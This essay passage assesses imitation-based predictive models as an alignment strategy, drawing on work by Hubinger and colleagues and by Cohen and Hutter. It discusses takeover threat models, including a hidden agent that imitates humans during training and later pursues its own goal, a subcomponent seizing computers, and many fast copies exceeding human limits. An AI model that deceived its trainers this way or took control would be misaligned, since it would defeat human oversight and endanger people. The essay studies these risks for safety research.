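A predictor can also be more useful than the people it predicts by working faster. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* points out that as technology improves, people could run a faithful simulation of a researcher faster, which would make the simulated researcher effectively superhuman.

Suppose a researcher thinks at 150 words a minute for an eight-hour day, and a predictor writes out every thought. That is 72,000 words, which the predictor would finish in 12 minutes if it wrote 100 words a second. A year of 250 working days would take 50 hours, and five years would take about ten days. Developers could run a hundred copies on different problems.

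A model can also imitate one researcher at their best every day. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a researcher who is always well rested and in a good mood. A researcher's work varies so much between good and bad days that a long run of good ones could be very useful for designing experiments, criticising arguments and writing code.

None of this raises the limit on how well the model can do a single task. Hubinger and colleagues call a system "narrowly superhuman" if it exceeds people on individual tasks, and say that simulating many such minds for a long time doesn't take it beyond that level. Speed also doesn't remove the limits described earlier on feeding results back into the model or taking many samples.

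### Why a predictor may not reach the ceiling

The five-year notebook in this example would contain 90 million words, and the predicted researcher would have to learn from them. People's brains change as they learn, but a trained model's parameters stay fixed while it writes. The model can use whatever earlier text fits in its input, but that may not replace years of study.

*You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that a longer input wouldn't solve this problem, because the way people come to understand a new subject is far beyond what the model can infer from examples. For instance, a model that studied records of a chess program improving from beginner to grandmaster might imitate a grandmaster well but be unable to continue improving to a superhuman level without further training.

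One reply is that a model could write out the calculations that made the chess program improve and use the results as it went along. Another is that better training methods might let a model imitate how people learn over longer periods. If developers instead keep updating the parameters as the model works, it can keep learning, but some of its behaviour comes from the updating method, and a safety argument based only on imitation would no longer cover that behaviour.

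Step-by-step reasoning has a similar drawback, because a model that predicts only humans has to reason as a human would. A person might divide a problem into parts that are easy for people and hard for the model, while an AI free to choose its own method would divide it differently. Hubinger and colleagues expect any competitive predictor to need step-by-step reasoning, because it gives the model more computation and makes the predicted author look like a good reasoner.

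They consider this a serious problem. Users could ask the model to predict a person whose strengths resemble its own, but that description might fit an AI better than any human. Users could also have the predicted people divide the problem to suit an AI, but those people would need to live in a world with AIs.

Hubinger and colleagues are less worried that a model will waste effort on trivia. To achieve a low loss, it has to predict the choice of synonyms and formatting as well as the ideas. Those details are comparatively easy to predict, and users can make them easier by specifying the style in the prompt.

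### Does imitating humans make the output safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes the model towards good imitation.

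Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Several of these suppose that part of the model develops a goal and takes over. For example, a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, and the part that decides might seize computers to improve its predictions. They reply that this part has only ever affected a calculation inside the model. The simplest account of its actions would leave out the outside world, so the part would have no reason to try to control that world.

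Another argument is that an agent hidden in the model could imitate people during training and pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent's only useful function in training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates humans. This takes no intelligence, so training should tend to replace the agent with something simpler. They admit that their argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the model.

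They also doubt that simulators in another universe could capture an imitator. If the simulators choose at random which important worlds to copy, a simpler explanation is that the data comes from a random important world, with no simulators involved.

Their reply about fictional AIs is the most useful one for the proposal. Suppose an imitator comes to believe it is writing the lines of a superintelligence in a story. If it is imitating a human novelist, it can describe how the character conquers the world, but it can't produce a plan that would work, because the novelist couldn't either. The ceiling on capability therefore gives some protection even when the text is about a malign AI, provided the predicted author is human.

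For models trained on modern text, the weakest part of Cohen and Hutter's argument is the assumption that humans produced the training data. AIs now write a substantial share of the web, and if they wrote a substantial share of the training data, a model that imitates it accurately will sometimes imitate AIs. The conclusion applies much better to a vintage model or one trained on carefully filtered text.

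Another objection to the appeal to history is that no human has ever controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, which is little evidence of how many people would do it if they could. A defender can answer that people usually gain power gradually and that hardly anyone wants extinction. But if an imitator is safe because it is no more powerful than a person, running many copies could remove that protection. A thousand fast copies of an ambitious politician might be able to do things that no politician ever could, even if each copy were a perfect imitation.

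Whether an answer could cause extinction is also a narrow test of safety. Human authors have written fraudulent accounts, propaganda and weapon designs, and a predictor restricted to human authors could write those too, so users would still have to choose which humans it predicts.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, and they consider such agents a serious extinction risk. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe all of today's leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that the KL penalty keeps close to a predictive base model. They find that this penalty doesn't reliably keep an agent's behaviour safe, so a safe base model wouldn't guarantee a safe assistant.

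### What the restriction costs in 2026

Hubinger and colleagues planned to use early powerful models to help align later ones. They hoped the first transformative language models would have abilities below max human. Conditioning on human authors would then sacrifice little capability, because the models would have few abilities that no human group could match. By the time models passed that level, people would have better methods for aligning them.

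AI systems have since proved results that no human had, including the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't show that the proof is beyond max human. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which about 270 skilled people could write in five years if each wrote 50 lines per working day. It is less clear whether they could have found the argument. Mathematicians had failed to find one since 1859, though they had never worked as a large group with perfect conditions and a five-year deadline.

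Even if such a group could have succeeded, a human-only predictor would be an awkward way to get the proof. Its users would have to describe a believable world where people found a proof, and the model would have to be able to find it while reasoning like a person. A company willing to accept a proof written by an AI could ask its best model directly.

The restriction also rules out more of the usual training than it did in 2023, when Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers used the vast majority of their computation for pre-training. They warned that if fine-tuning turned models into something other than predictors, their approach would require developers to stop it or change it substantially. Reinforcement learning is now such a large part of training that giving it up could make a leading model much less capable, even on tasks well below the human ceiling.

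Predicting only humans also creates a problem for ordinary assistants, because a predicted human will say no when users ask whether it is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers to identify their source correctly. Either method makes the condition stranger. If the model is an agent and not a predictor, training it to say that it is human also trains it to lie.

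Much valuable work in 2026 also starts from something an AI has made. People might want a reader's guide to the Riemann proof, or a review of code written by an AI. Putting that material in the prompt would reveal that capable AIs exist, so users couldn't get this work by conditioning on an AI-free world.

Answers limited to what humans could produce could still be very valuable. Five years of work by the best group in a field is far more than most problems ever receive, and a predictor that did even a tenth of that work in a few weeks would be extremely useful. The best uses are probably those where people can judge the answers themselves, such as proposing experiments, finding mistakes in an argument or suggesting ways to divide a research problem.

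Users could also ask how to use predictors safely. Hubinger and colleagues think humans are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment as a whole, so the model is more likely to predict a human author rather than an AI. The predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists. Careful developers would then have spent their lead over less careful ones building a predictor they couldn't safely use.

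The plan can still work after models surpass the best human work in some subjects. A model could be better at mathematics than any group of mathematicians while humans could still do the safety research people need. But that research has to be finished in time to be useful, and a developer who asks only for human work may be competing with others who use equally capable models without that limit.
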